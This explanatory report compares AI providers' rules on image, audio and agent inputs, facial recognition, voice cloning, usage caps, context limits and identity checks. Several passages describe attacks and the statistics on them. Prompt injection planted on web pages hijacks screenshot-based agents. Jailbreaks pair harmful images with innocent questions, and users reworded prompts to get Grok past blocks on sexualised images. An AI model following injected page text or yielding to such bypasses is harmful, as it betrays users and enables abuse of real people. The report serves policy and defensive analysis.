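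Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software, face this problem constantly. *SnapGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for such attacks, describes an agent that works from screenshots. At each step, the agent receives the user's instruction, a record of its past actions and a picture of the current web page, then returns the next action, such as clicking a button. It may mistake text on the page for an instruction from the user. *VPI-Bench* (2025) put malicious instructions on web pages in 306 test cases. These attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that could operate a whole computer and up to 100% of the time against agents limited to a browser.

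Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on this risk. VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reported a 31% success rate for attacks on the browser agent of Opus 4.8, whose system card appeared in May, without safeguards.

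In July, Opus 5 resisted prompt injection much better than Opus 4.8 had. Anthropic reported in its system card that this was the largest improvement in agent safety between the two models, and that it held across coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, a security firm, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

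Anthropic ran the browser test on its own product, and real attackers may find methods that its testers did not. The figures also don't separate instructions hidden in images from those in ordinary page text. Comparisons with rivals are difficult because, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI had published injection results for GPT-5.5 only for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and Google had published none for Gemini 3. Still, the change between Anthropic's own models is large, and those models continued to accept images.

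### Withholding, delaying or screening

The case for withholding a modality altogether is weak. A user who can't send a screenshot or recording of a harmful request can type it, and persistent attackers often succeed with text. Withholding images might do more good if a picture could get someone dangerous help that a written description couldn't, for example with laboratory equipment that is hard to describe. Most of these experiments measure how often models refuse, so they provide little evidence about whether this happens.

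Blocking images at the API also can't undo any damage that training on images did to the model's handling of text. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma 3, the first of Google's Gemma models to accept images, and less often against Gemma 2. The paper suggests that adding vision disrupted the earlier safety training, though its experiment cannot confirm this. Gemma 4 also accepts images, but attacks on it succeeded only 12.3% of the time. If adding vision did cause the damage, Google seems to have repaired it without removing image input.

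Screening has better support, provided it covers more than text. Zhang and colleagues had the video models describe any harmful content they saw before deciding whether to answer. Harmful answers to the innocent-sounding questions fell from 48.3% to 0.8% without retraining. Apparently the models could already recognize the harmful content, and describing it helped them use that information. A provider would also have to check how often models using this method refuse questions about harmless videos, since a model could reach 0.8% by refusing nearly everything.

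A provider can't screen images or audio with a text classifier alone. Llama 3.1 Guard, which researchers often use to judge whether an answer is safe, cannot read images, so *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) gave it the written prompt associated with each picture. When a customer uploads a photograph without such a prompt, the provider must train a classifier on images or have another model describe the photograph first, and a poor description could leave out the dangerous part. Similarly, transcribing speech preserves the words but loses cues such as a child's voice. Detectors can also block legitimate material, which is why *WAInjectBench* (2025) tests them on 948 harmless images as well as 2,022 malicious ones.

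Safeguards can fail even when they screen the right material. Anthropic tested two sets of browser safeguards against an attacker that combined many known techniques. Without either set, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The old safeguards lowered that only to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. A provider's announcement that it screens every input is therefore very little evidence that its safeguards work, unless it also publishes such a comparison.

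A delay makes sense while a developer builds and tests these safeguards, and it should end when the tests are good enough. The tests need to include harmful pictures paired with innocent questions, videos whose meaning depends on what happens in them, and voices that change what a safe answer would be. A developer that only turned its written test set into screenshots and recordings would probably have missed most of the failures described here. Developers also need to repeat the tests for each version of a model. For example, the reasoning variant of Qwen3.5-9B refused almost as many typed requests as the ordinary version, but only about half of the pictures.

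Withholding images from agents would still leave them exposed to instructions in ordinary text, and even good screening will miss some attacks. Customers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do. The firm in Vienna could let the model draft a decision on each claim but require an employee to approve any payment. A notice in a car window could then lead the model to write a bad draft, but the employee would have a chance to catch it.

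## Which uses of faces, voices and locations are still restricted?

Some harmful uses of images and audio need no jailbreak. Understanding AI gives the example of a man who asks a young woman in a bar for her phone number and photographs her when she declines. If an app then identifies her, he may be able to turn up at her home or workplace the next day. He doesn't need to disguise his request, and the harm comes from a correct answer. Copying someone's voice from a recording without permission is harmful in the same way.

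Providers can restrict uses of faces, voices and locations by training the model to refuse, building a check into the API feature, or prohibiting the use in the contract. Refusals affect everyone, including people with good reasons to ask. A contract can make exceptions, such as when the subject consents, but a stalker can ignore it until the provider notices.

The table shows where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had put their rules by late 2026.

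| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a person in an image | Contract bans it | Model refuses; contract bans facial recognition used for tracking | Contract requires consent where the law does | No specific rule |
| Inferring sensitive traits | Contract bans it | Contract bans inferring listed traits from biometric data | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Locating a photograph | Contract bans inferring private information about a person | Contract bans locating people to harm them | Contract bans tracking people without consent | Contract bans stalking and doxing |
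| Copying a voice | API feature for approved customers, with recorded consent | Not offered | API feature on request, with recorded consent | API feature in the US except Illinois; no consent recording |
| Editing pictures of real people | Contract requires consent | Not offered | Contract bans non-consensual intimate images and deceptive impersonation | Contract bans sexualised edits; Grok's account on X blocks some |

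### Naming people and judging them by their faces

OpenAI has the broadest contractual rule. Its *Service terms* (2026) prohibit customers from using image or video input to help identify a person or to infer private or sensitive information about one. The rule has no exception for celebrities or people who consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) add narrower bans, such as one on building facial recognition databases without consent. OpenAI can grant individual partners exceptions to the usage policies, but the service terms don't provide for exceptions to the ban on identifying people.

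Claude itself refuses to name people in images, according to *Vision*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Anthropic's contractual rules are looser, because its *Usage Policy* prohibits using facial recognition to track people without their consent but allows analysis that people have agreed to, including in consumer apps where the user has opted in. A developer whose users had all agreed to face recognition might therefore comply with the contract and still get a refusal. Amazon's Nova models also refuse to name people, according to AWS's *Image understanding limitations*.

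Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) contains no general ban on naming people. It prohibits customers from using biometric data without legally required consent, and Google may make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic reasons. In 2025, Gemini readily named celebrities whom OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to name. A short instruction claiming permission could get those models to name them too, so the models were still able to identify the celebrities.

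xAI's rules are in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which calls the company by that name. It bans violating a person's privacy, stalking, and doxing (exposing someone's private details), but has no specific rule on recognising faces.

Much of the policy language on sensitive traits follows European law. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. OpenAI's rule on emotions and Anthropic's list of traits closely match these provisions. OpenAI updated its policies on 29 January 2025, days before the prohibitions took effect, to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". The EU's data protection law also generally requires explicit consent, or another specific legal ground,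 before a company uses biometric data to identify someone.

Suppose the insurance firm in Vienna wanted software to judge from videos whether claimants looked nervous. Anthropic prohibits systems that infer emotions unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. OpenAI's rule on emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so it would not apply to a claimant filming at home. The firm would still have to comply with OpenAI's separate ban on classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data.

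### Finding where a photograph was taken

In April 2025, users found that OpenAI's o3 could often work out where an ordinary photograph had been taken. o3 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through intermediate steps before answering, and it could crop and enlarge parts of the picture as it did so. GPT-4 had usually got no closer than the city. People worried that a stranger could use a picture from someone's social media account to find their home or the café they visited every morning.

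A model can use street signs, buildings and plants to infer where a photograph was taken, so stripping the location data from the file does not prevent this. Phones often save GPS coordinates with a photograph, but Claude, for example, receives none of that metadata.

None of the four companies has a general ban on working out where a photograph was taken. Anthropic comes closest to addressing the problem. It bans identifying or locating people from their anonymous activity in order to harass, surveil or harm them. This rule and the other companies' rules on privacy and tracking are hard to enforce in the model, because it usually receives only a picture and a question, and a journalist checking whether a war photograph is genuine may ask the same question as a stalker.

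Refusing all questions about locations would block more harmless requests than refusing to identify faces does, because many questions about places concern a landmark or a holiday, while identifying a face always reveals something about a person. A narrower rule against giving the exact address of a private home shown in a photograph seems reasonable. It would sometimes frustrate people asking about their own pictures, but they have other ways to find out where they were.

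### Copying a voice

In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-4o, which produced speech directly, by limiting customers to preset voices based on recordings of actors. In testing, the model had occasionally begun to imitate the user's own voice unprompted, so OpenAI added a classifier that stopped the output if it strayed from the chosen preset. These limits protected users' acquaintances from impersonation without requiring OpenAI to check each customer. The choice of presets still led to a dispute over likeness, which Biometric Update recalled in an article on likeness protection. The actress Scarlett Johansson complained that one of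 the voices sounded like her. OpenAI denied imitating her but withdrew the voice.

OpenAI now sells voice cloning to eligible customers, who must go through its sales team. They upload a sample of the voice and a second recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent, available in 16 languages. The system rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the two voices don't match. Any API customer can create a new voice from a written description, but OpenAI tells them not to request the voice of a named person, a fictional character or a child.

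Google's consent statement, in Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*, is almost identical. In September 2025, Google Cloud still required customers to request access to voice cloning.

These checks are useful but leave gaps. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* notes that some systems can clone a voice from a single sentence, and recommends recording consent directly from a microphone instead of accepting an uploaded file. OpenAI accepts uploads, and its matching test can show that two recordings contain the same voice, but not that the voice's owner made either of them. The consent sentence also permits OpenAI to create a voice model without naming the customer or the purpose. The sales review and the contract have to cover those gaps.

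xAI asks for less. Under the rules in xAI's *Custom Voices*, a customer can create a voice from an audio clip of up to two minutes, and the file is the only thing the API requires. Creating voices through the API takes an Enterprise plan, but customers can make up to 30 for free in xAI's web console. The contract still prohibits deceptive impersonation, though nothing in the upload process tests for it.

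xAI offers the feature only in the United States, so the Viennese firm could not use it, and it excludes Illinois. The company gives no reason, but a likely one is the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, the consent law that made OpenAI wary of recognising faces in 2023. The Act also covers voiceprints and lets individuals sue companies that break it. It has already had effects far beyond the state. The American Civil Liberties Union used it in 2020 to sue Clearview AI, which had built a search engine for faces from photographs it collected online. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its technology to individual customers anywhere in the country, as Understanding AI recounts.

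### Did charging for Grok's image tools make them safer?

In early January 2026, users got Grok to create and publish sexualised images of minors on X, xAI's social network. xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited sexualising children, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted. Researchers also found that Grok was making thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

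Requiring payment has some value as a safety measure. A subscription usually leaves a billing record that can help investigators link an account to a person, and someone who loses an account has to pay again to return. Charging probably also deters people who would make such images only because it is free and easy.

But a subscriber can still edit a photograph to undress a colleague, and tracing the subscriber later won't undo the harm. Tracing also depends on someone finding the image, reporting it and persuading the police or the company to act. A payment record is weaker evidence of identity than a checked document, because people can pay with someone else's card. The restriction also looks commercial, since anyone could lift it by subscribing.

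Five days later, xAI announced a block to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block also covered premium subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI kept the paid-only rule as well. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reported a further limit on generating images of real people in a state of undress, but only where the law forbids such images.

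Neither the block nor the paywall covered every way of reaching the model. On the evening of the announcement, reporters used a free account in the separate Grok app to make revealing images of a person in a bikini, according to techyes. In the UK, The Verge found that people with free accounts on X and Grok could still undress real women in photographs, often after rewording their requests, as TechSpot reported. Because these accounts were free, the paywall did not make their users traceable. xAI may have closed these gaps since.

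Payment may therefore help a provider enforce a ban, but it cannot replace one. OpenAI required users of Sora 2, its video generator, to attest that the people in an uploaded picture had consented. Users could easily lie about this, so much of the protection had to come from other measures. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* describes these measures, including stricter moderation of pictures of young-looking people and watermarks on shared videos.

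Laws increasingly target the images themselves. X attributed its British restrictions to a law against creating non-consensual deepfakes, and both the UK media regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general opened investigations. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), dated the same month, sets out the company's removal process. In the EU, a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026. Limiting image tools to paying customers gives a provider little protection against such laws, because the images those customers make can still be illegal.

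### The cost to lawful users

Blind people still bear much of the burden of the rules on faces. OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 make no exception for them, three years after the dispute over Be My Eyes and face blurring.

Understanding AI proposed a law that would let people use facial recognition on those they already know but not on strangers. A reader's comment under the article turned this into a technical rule that would let an app match a face against photographs the user supplies but not against a database the app supplies. An app for blind people could then recognise a friend at the door. A stalker could still supply a photograph of his target, but requiring each person in the user's collection to agree would largely fix that. Anthropic's contract already seems to leave room for such an app, but the app would not work with its model.

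It is less clear how much a chatbot's refusal to identify faces protects strangers. Other start-ups had begun to offer face search to the public by 2023, so a determined stalker has alternatives. The refusal probably prevents some impulsive searches, though, because it keeps face search out of an app that many people already use. Celebrities benefit less, since naming an actor on a film poster exposes almost nothing, but it is hard to decide who is famous enough to be named.

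Police have used Clearview's facial recognition to identify child molesters and bank robbers, so a total ban would also harm people. OpenAI allows law enforcement uses only after it has reviewed them. Anthropic prohibits facial recognition in law enforcement monitoring, though it may agree to different terms with some government customers.

Likeness rules can also restrict satire and depictions of history. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI tightened its protection of performers in October 2025 after objections led by the actor Bryan Cranston, but argued that there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures. Martin Luther King's daughter Bernice asked people to stop depicting her father.

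The consent check for voices excludes some of the people who could benefit most from cloning. One of Voice Engine's first partners, a hospital group in Rhode Island, used a video that a young patient had recorded for a school project to recreate her voice after she lost her fluent speech. A patient who can no longer speak clearly may be unable to read OpenAI's consent sentence aloud, even if she has many old recordings. OpenAI could accept a signed statement and a doctor's confirmation instead. Staff would have to review each request by hand, but they already screen every customer who wants to clone a voice.

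## What are usage caps and context limits for?

Usage caps restrict how fast a customer can send requests and how much it can spend in a month, while context limits restrict how much text fits into one request. Both apply regardless of the customer's purpose, unlike a provider's rules on faces and voices.

Usage caps seem designed more to share out capacity and avoid unexpected bills than to prevent abuse, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all list preventing abuse among their reasons. Low limits on new accounts probably reduce fraud and spam, but they do little to stop someone who needs only a few harmful answers.

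### How a rate limit works

Providers cap several measures of usage at once. OpenAI's developer guide, *Rate limits*, lists limits on requests and tokens per minute and per day, images per minute and, for some models, minutes of audio per minute. A customer who reaches any one of these limits gets an error, even if they are still under the others. The limits apply to an organisation or to a project within it, so employees with separate API keys share one allowance.

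Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the company's method of limiting usage, called a token bucket. The customer's allowance works like a bucket that starts full, empties as requests arrive and refills at a steady rate. Engineers used the method long before language models existed, and it can count requests as easily as tokens of text.

Suppose the insurance firm in Vienna is on Start, the lowest of Anthropic's standard tiers. It can send up to 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute to Claude Fable 5.2, the company's top general model since November 2026. On Monday morning its software submits 21 claims at once, each 25,000 tokens long. The first 20 use all 500,000 tokens in the bucket, so the API rejects the last one, although the firm has used only about half a percent of its request allowance. The bucket refills by about 8,333 tokens a second, so the firm can send the last claim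 after three seconds. If Anthropic instead reset the count once a minute, the firm might have to wait most of a minute. Google resets its daily request limit at a fixed time, midnight in California, which is usually 9 a.m. in Vienna.

The firm might get an error sooner. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can fail even when the total for the minute is low. Anthropic also applies ramp limits, which stop a customer's usage of a model from growing too suddenly. Each minute, the customer can go one step above its highest recent usage, until it reaches the ordinary rate limit. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI advises customers already sending a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, reaching 40 million tokens a minute would take about two and a half hours.

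The companies also count tokens differently. OpenAI estimates the length of the request, compares it with the maximum answer length the customer has set, and counts the larger number. A customer who allows for very long answers can therefore reach its limit even when the answers are short. Anthropic counts output separately, as the model produces it. It also leaves out most cached input, which is text it stored after an earlier request and does not have to process again. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, the customer can send 10 million input tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million.

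### Moving up the tiers

The table compares the usage tiers in the three companies' documentation from late 2026. Google shows its per-minute limits only to logged-in customers.

| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly ceiling | Limits per minute on a top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | Being in a supported country | $100 | None published for Astra |
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | 5,000 requests, 1 million tokens (Astra) |
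| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 | 10,000 requests, 4 million tokens |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | 15,000 requests, 40 million tokens |
| Anthropic Evaluation | New account or little usage | Not published | Lower than Start |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens (Fable 5.2) |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 | 10,000 requests, 1.5 million input tokens |
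| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 | 13,000 requests, 4 million input tokens |
| Google Free | Active project or free trial | Not applicable | Shown in the account |
| Google Tier 1 | Linked billing account | $250 | Shown in the account |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since first payment | $2,000 | Shown in the account |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | Shown in the account |

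All three companies move customers up to higher tiers automatically. OpenAI looks only at how much credit a customer has bought. Anthropic publishes no thresholds and does not define "account standing", so a customer can't tell in advance when it will move up. Customers who need more than Scale allows can negotiate a Custom tier, which has no monthly ceiling. Google counts money spent on any of its cloud services and adds a waiting period. In rare cases, its reviewers refuse to upgrade a customer who meets both conditions.

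OpenAI recently changed its tiers. A September version of its *Rate limits* had five paid tiers, and a customer had to pay $1,000 to reach the $200,000 ceiling. By late November, $500 was enough. The lowest paid tier's monthly ceiling also rose from $100 to $500, its Astra request limit rose tenfold, and its Astra token limit doubled.

Higher tiers mostly give customers more of the same service. OpenAI warns that reaching a tier does not open every model, and that a customer may see a rate limit for a model it cannot use. Anthropic excludes Evaluation customers from fast mode, a more expensive setting that produces output faster. For Google, the important step is from free to paid. Google's *Billing* explains that free accounts can use only certain models, and customers must pay for the more advanced ones. Paying also stops Google from using their prompts to improve its products. In a roundup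 of November's new models, TecAdmin (2026) noted that the free tier included only one of the four Gemini 4 models, a fast everyday model called Hydrogen.

Customers can't get access to Claude Mythos 5.2 by spending more on the API. It costs the same per token as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic sells it mainly to organisations it has verified. A usage tier is therefore separate from an access level, although both look to the customer like permission to use a model.

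For heavy users, the monthly ceiling usually matters more than the per-minute limit. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens. A Start customer that sent 500,000 uncached tokens every minute would spend at least $4 a minute and reach its $500 ceiling in about two hours. Anthropic would then pause the account until the first of the next month, unless the customer got a higher limit. On OpenAI's Grow tier, a customer sending GPT-6.2 Astra 40 million tokens a minute at the same price per token would use up $200,000 in less than eleven hours.

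These ceilings also protect customers from their own mistakes. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that one developer's Gemini charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, even after the developer had deleted all the keys. Google now has a second spending limit, measured over ten minutes, ranging from $10 on Tier 1 to $200 on Tier 3. Google says this limit is meant to prevent unexpected charges, but does not apply it to every account.

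### Why long inputs are expensive

A rate limit controls the total amount of text a customer sends, but providers also have reason to care how much arrives in one request. A language model produces each new token by relating it to the tokens before it, an operation called attention. For every earlier token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant that token is, and the value to bring in its information. The server keeps the keys and values in memory so it does not have to recompute them for each new token.

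Each layer divides this work among several attention heads, and some heads may share the same keys and values. What the server must store depends on the number of separate sets, called key-value heads. For each token, the memory in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value, each a list of numbers whose length is the head dimension. An open-weight model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte, for every token. An input of 8,192 tokens therefore needs about 2.7 GB, one of 32,768 tokens about 10.7 GB, and one of a million tokens about 328 GB, in addition to the memory for the model's weights.

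The same memory could hold 122 requests of 8,192 tokens each, so one customer with a very long document can displace many customers with short questions. Computation grows even faster than memory as the input gets longer. With ordinary attention, the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

The designs of the leading closed models are unpublished, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for GPT-6.2 or Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic may have found ways to use much less memory. For example, storing each number in one byte would halve the total, as would halving the number of key-value heads. The formula explains why long inputs cost more, but outsiders cannot use it to work out how much more these companies pay to process them.

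### From 8,192 tokens to a million

Context windows grew about 128-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2. The last column of the table shows the memory a full window would need in the open-weight model above. These figures are only a common basis for comparison, since the models listed may be built quite differently.

| Date | Model | Context window in tokens | Who could use it | Memory in the example model |
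|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192 | Customers admitted from the waiting list | 2.7 GB |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | Paying developers | 42 GB |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | 200,000 | Ordinary customers | 66 GB |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 million | Highest usage tiers | 328 GB |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 1 million | Ordinary customers | 328 GB |
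| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.05 million | Customers with access to the model | 344 GB |

A low rate limit could keep customers from making much use of even GPT-4's small context window. Under OpenAI's old five-tier scheme, a Tier 1 customer could send 500 requests a minute to GPT-4 but only 10,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's page for the model. One request that filled the window would use up most of that minute's tokens.

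Anthropic could offer much longer inputs well before it sold them widely. When it launched Claude 3, it said that all three models could take more than a million tokens and that it might allow this for select customers. The software developer Simon Willison recalled that statement when Sonnet 4 got a million-token window, and noted that Google and OpenAI already had models with windows of that size (*Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*, 2025).

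Even then, Anthropic restricted the window on its own platform to customers on Tier 4, its highest standard tier at the time, or with custom limits. Willison pointed out that customers had to buy at least $400 of credit to reach Tier 4. Inputs over 200,000 tokens also cost twice as much per token. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) attributed the higher price to "increased computational requirements" and promised broader access within weeks. It also offered the long window through Amazon's and Google's cloud services without mentioning a tier, which fits a capacity shortage on Anthropic's own platform better than a worry about how people would use long inputs.

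Anthropic opened the million-token window to ordinary customers on 13 March 2026, after seven months rather than weeks. The tier requirement stayed in place until then, according to Ozmen, who writes an unofficial guide to Claude's command-line tools. Anthropic also dropped the surcharge and let customers use their full rate limits at any length, according to its announcement, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. The older Sonnet 4 and 4.5 kept both the surcharge and the tier requirement, according to another unofficial guide published the next day, *Claude 1M Context GA* (2026). The newer models may cost less to run on long inputs. Anthropic may also have accepted a lower profit on those inputs to keep up with its competitors.

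The change would have helped the firm in Vienna. In 2025, the firm would have had to split its 300,000-token claim file if it had bought less than $400 of credit, and it might have missed a contradiction between a letter in one half and a policy in the other. Reading the whole file with Sonnet 4 on Tier 4 would have cost $1.80. With Sonnet 4.6, it cost $0.90 and required no special tier.

Long inputs still cost money to provide, however. In September 2026 OpenAI still charged extra for long inputs to GPT-6 Astra, and it has a separate rate limit for long requests to some models. Two months earlier it had cut a context limit for its subscribers from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 "to reduce usage", according to Android Authority. Google suggests a smaller context window as one remedy for customers who keep hitting its ten-minute spending limit.

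### Do caps slow misuse?

A cap could limit misuse that depends on volume, such as spam or copying a model, and give the provider time to notice abusers before they do much damage. Anthropic says its low limits for new accounts help prevent fraud and abuse. This is plausible, because without them a criminal with a stolen card would have the full service on the first day.

The limits on the next tier are high enough to allow a great deal of spam. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, costs $0.50 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin. Ignoring the small cost of the prompts, a Start customer's $500 a month would pay for a billion tokens, or about five million messages of 200 tokens each. Producing them would take about 42 hours at Anthropic's limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute. The rate limit therefore gives Anthropic nearly two days to catch the account, if its monitoring works.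 On Fable 5.2 the same money would pay for only 62,500 messages, so a top model's price restricts high-volume misuse more than the rate limit does.

Usage caps offer almost no protection when a single answer is dangerous. The automated attacker that Wang, Lin and colleagues tested often succeeded within ten rewordings of a request. That is far fewer requests than any paying customer can send in a minute, so a cap low enough to stop the attack would make the API useless for ordinary work.

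Caps give providers more time to detect abuse if customers cannot pay to remove them. Google's 30-day wait for Tier 3 is better in this respect than OpenAI's scheme, which lists no waiting period. A customer who buys $500 of credit, the monthly ceiling on Build, qualifies for a ceiling 400 times as high. Abusers can also spread their requests over many accounts, and a provider can prevent this only by checking who is behind the accounts.

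OpenAI makes a better case for caps in its advice to developers who build products on its models. It tells them to limit what each of their users can do in a day, week or month, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds the limit. It also suggests allowing bulk processing and automated social media posts only for trusted customers. Reaching this kind of cap would lead someone to look at the account. The developer is also better placed than OpenAI to set it, since OpenAI's own limits apply to the developer's whole organisation rather than to individual users of its product.

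The providers' own limits are aimed less at misuse. OpenAI says its limits help prevent abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to overload it, which is an attack on capacity. Anthropic mentions misuse before capacity, but it exempts cached text from its limit on input tokens, which makes sense only if the aim is to save computation. An attacker could send the same long jailbreak hundreds of times with a different ending, and most of the text would not count towards the limit.

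Anthropic also lets customers submit requests in batches and collect the answers later, at half price for Fable 5.2. A Start customer can have 200,000 batch requests waiting, and ramp limits do not apply. Google lets a Tier 1 customer queue 5 million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and a Tier 2 customer 500 million. Batching helps providers even out demand, but it also suits spammers because they can usually wait for the output.

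OpenAI's recent changes also suggest that usage caps are not mainly for safety. *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, February 2026) described how the company had begun selling extra credits to users who reached their limits on Sora and its coding agent, Codex. In August it removed the caps on text-only messages for free ChatGPT users but kept them for files, images and voice (Engadget, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*). This would be an odd choice if the caps were mainly for safety, because attackers can do most of what they want with typed requests. In the same autumn that OpenAI relaxed its API tiers, it rated its new GPT-6.2 models at its Critical level for cybersecurity risk. It evidently did not rely on low usage caps to contain that risk, but tightened its safeguards and accepted that these would block some legitimate security research.

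Capacity does not explain every cap. Haiku 5.5 costs one-eightieth as much per token as Fable 5.2, yet Anthropic gives it only four times the token allowance on Start, the same as the much larger Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have wanted a simple table, or to prevent new customers from generating unlimited text on a cheap model. The second explanation is hard to assess because none of the three companies' rate-limit guides gives figures on how much misuse the caps have prevented.

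Limiting context may also improve safety, because research has found that very long inputs can weaken a model's safeguards. This could have justified Anthropic's restriction on its million-token window, but Anthropic did not mention safeguards when it announced the restriction or when it announced its removal. A $400 purchase is also a poor test of whether someone will misuse a long input, and Google has let people try a million-token window for free on some models.

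If long inputs do weaken safeguards, a provider should test its models at the full length of the context window and screen long requests more strictly where the models fail. A shorter window would also reduce the risk, but it would stop a law firm from submitting a whole case file in one request, and attackers could still use the shorter jailbreaks that already work.

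## How do providers check who a customer is?

To stop abusers from spreading their requests over many accounts, a provider has to find out who is behind each account. It can check an email address or phone number, a payment card, a location, a government identity document, a company's owners, or the purpose of the work. Stricter checks make false accounts harder to open, but even a passport check can't show who uses an account afterwards.

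### Email, payment card and country

Verifying an email address or phone number shows only that someone can receive messages there. Disposable email addresses are free, and phone numbers are cheap to rent.

A payment card is better evidence of who a customer is, because a bank has usually checked the holder's identity. But the card may be stolen, and virtual cards let one person use many card numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that combined virtual cards with disposable email addresses. Cards can still help a provider connect accounts that seem unrelated. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists shared payment methods among the patterns found in accounts that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

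Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit use of their services in unsupported countries, including China. To enforce such a rule, a provider can check a customer's IP address, which shows where a connection seems to come from. Customers can disguise their location by routing requests through a rented server or someone's home connection in a supported country. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in an unsupported region had used Claude through rented US servers for work on highly dangerous bird flu, exchanging thousands of messages with it over several weeks. Anthropic judged that Claude had helped only a little, because the company's classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models.

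### Identity documents

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for API customers called Verified Organization. Someone from the organisation had to present a government ID from a country where OpenAI offered its API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI said some organisations would not be eligible, according to Gülen's *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (2025).

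OpenAI required developers to be verified before using some of its most advanced models and features, including the reasoning model o3 and the image generator gpt-image-1. *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access* reported that OpenAI's stated aim was to reduce misuse and policy violations while keeping its models open to a broad range of developers. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, analysts at the research firm Forrester expected that OpenAI also wanted to be able to block developers from certain countries and tie each developer to a single organisation.

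As of August 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* no longer mentions 90 days and allows each person to verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards. It rejects scans, photocopies and digital IDs, and may ask for a selfie to compare with the ID photograph. For some products it also verifies the business, which may involve checking company documents against official registration or tax records.

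Suppose the head of IT at the insurance firm in Vienna uses her passport to verify the firm. OpenAI then has good evidence that a real person vouched for it. If a sister company needs its own verified account, a colleague will have to present a different ID. But this check doesn't help if someone steals the firm's API key, since requests made with the key will seem to come from a verified customer. Anthropic found that criminals had used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

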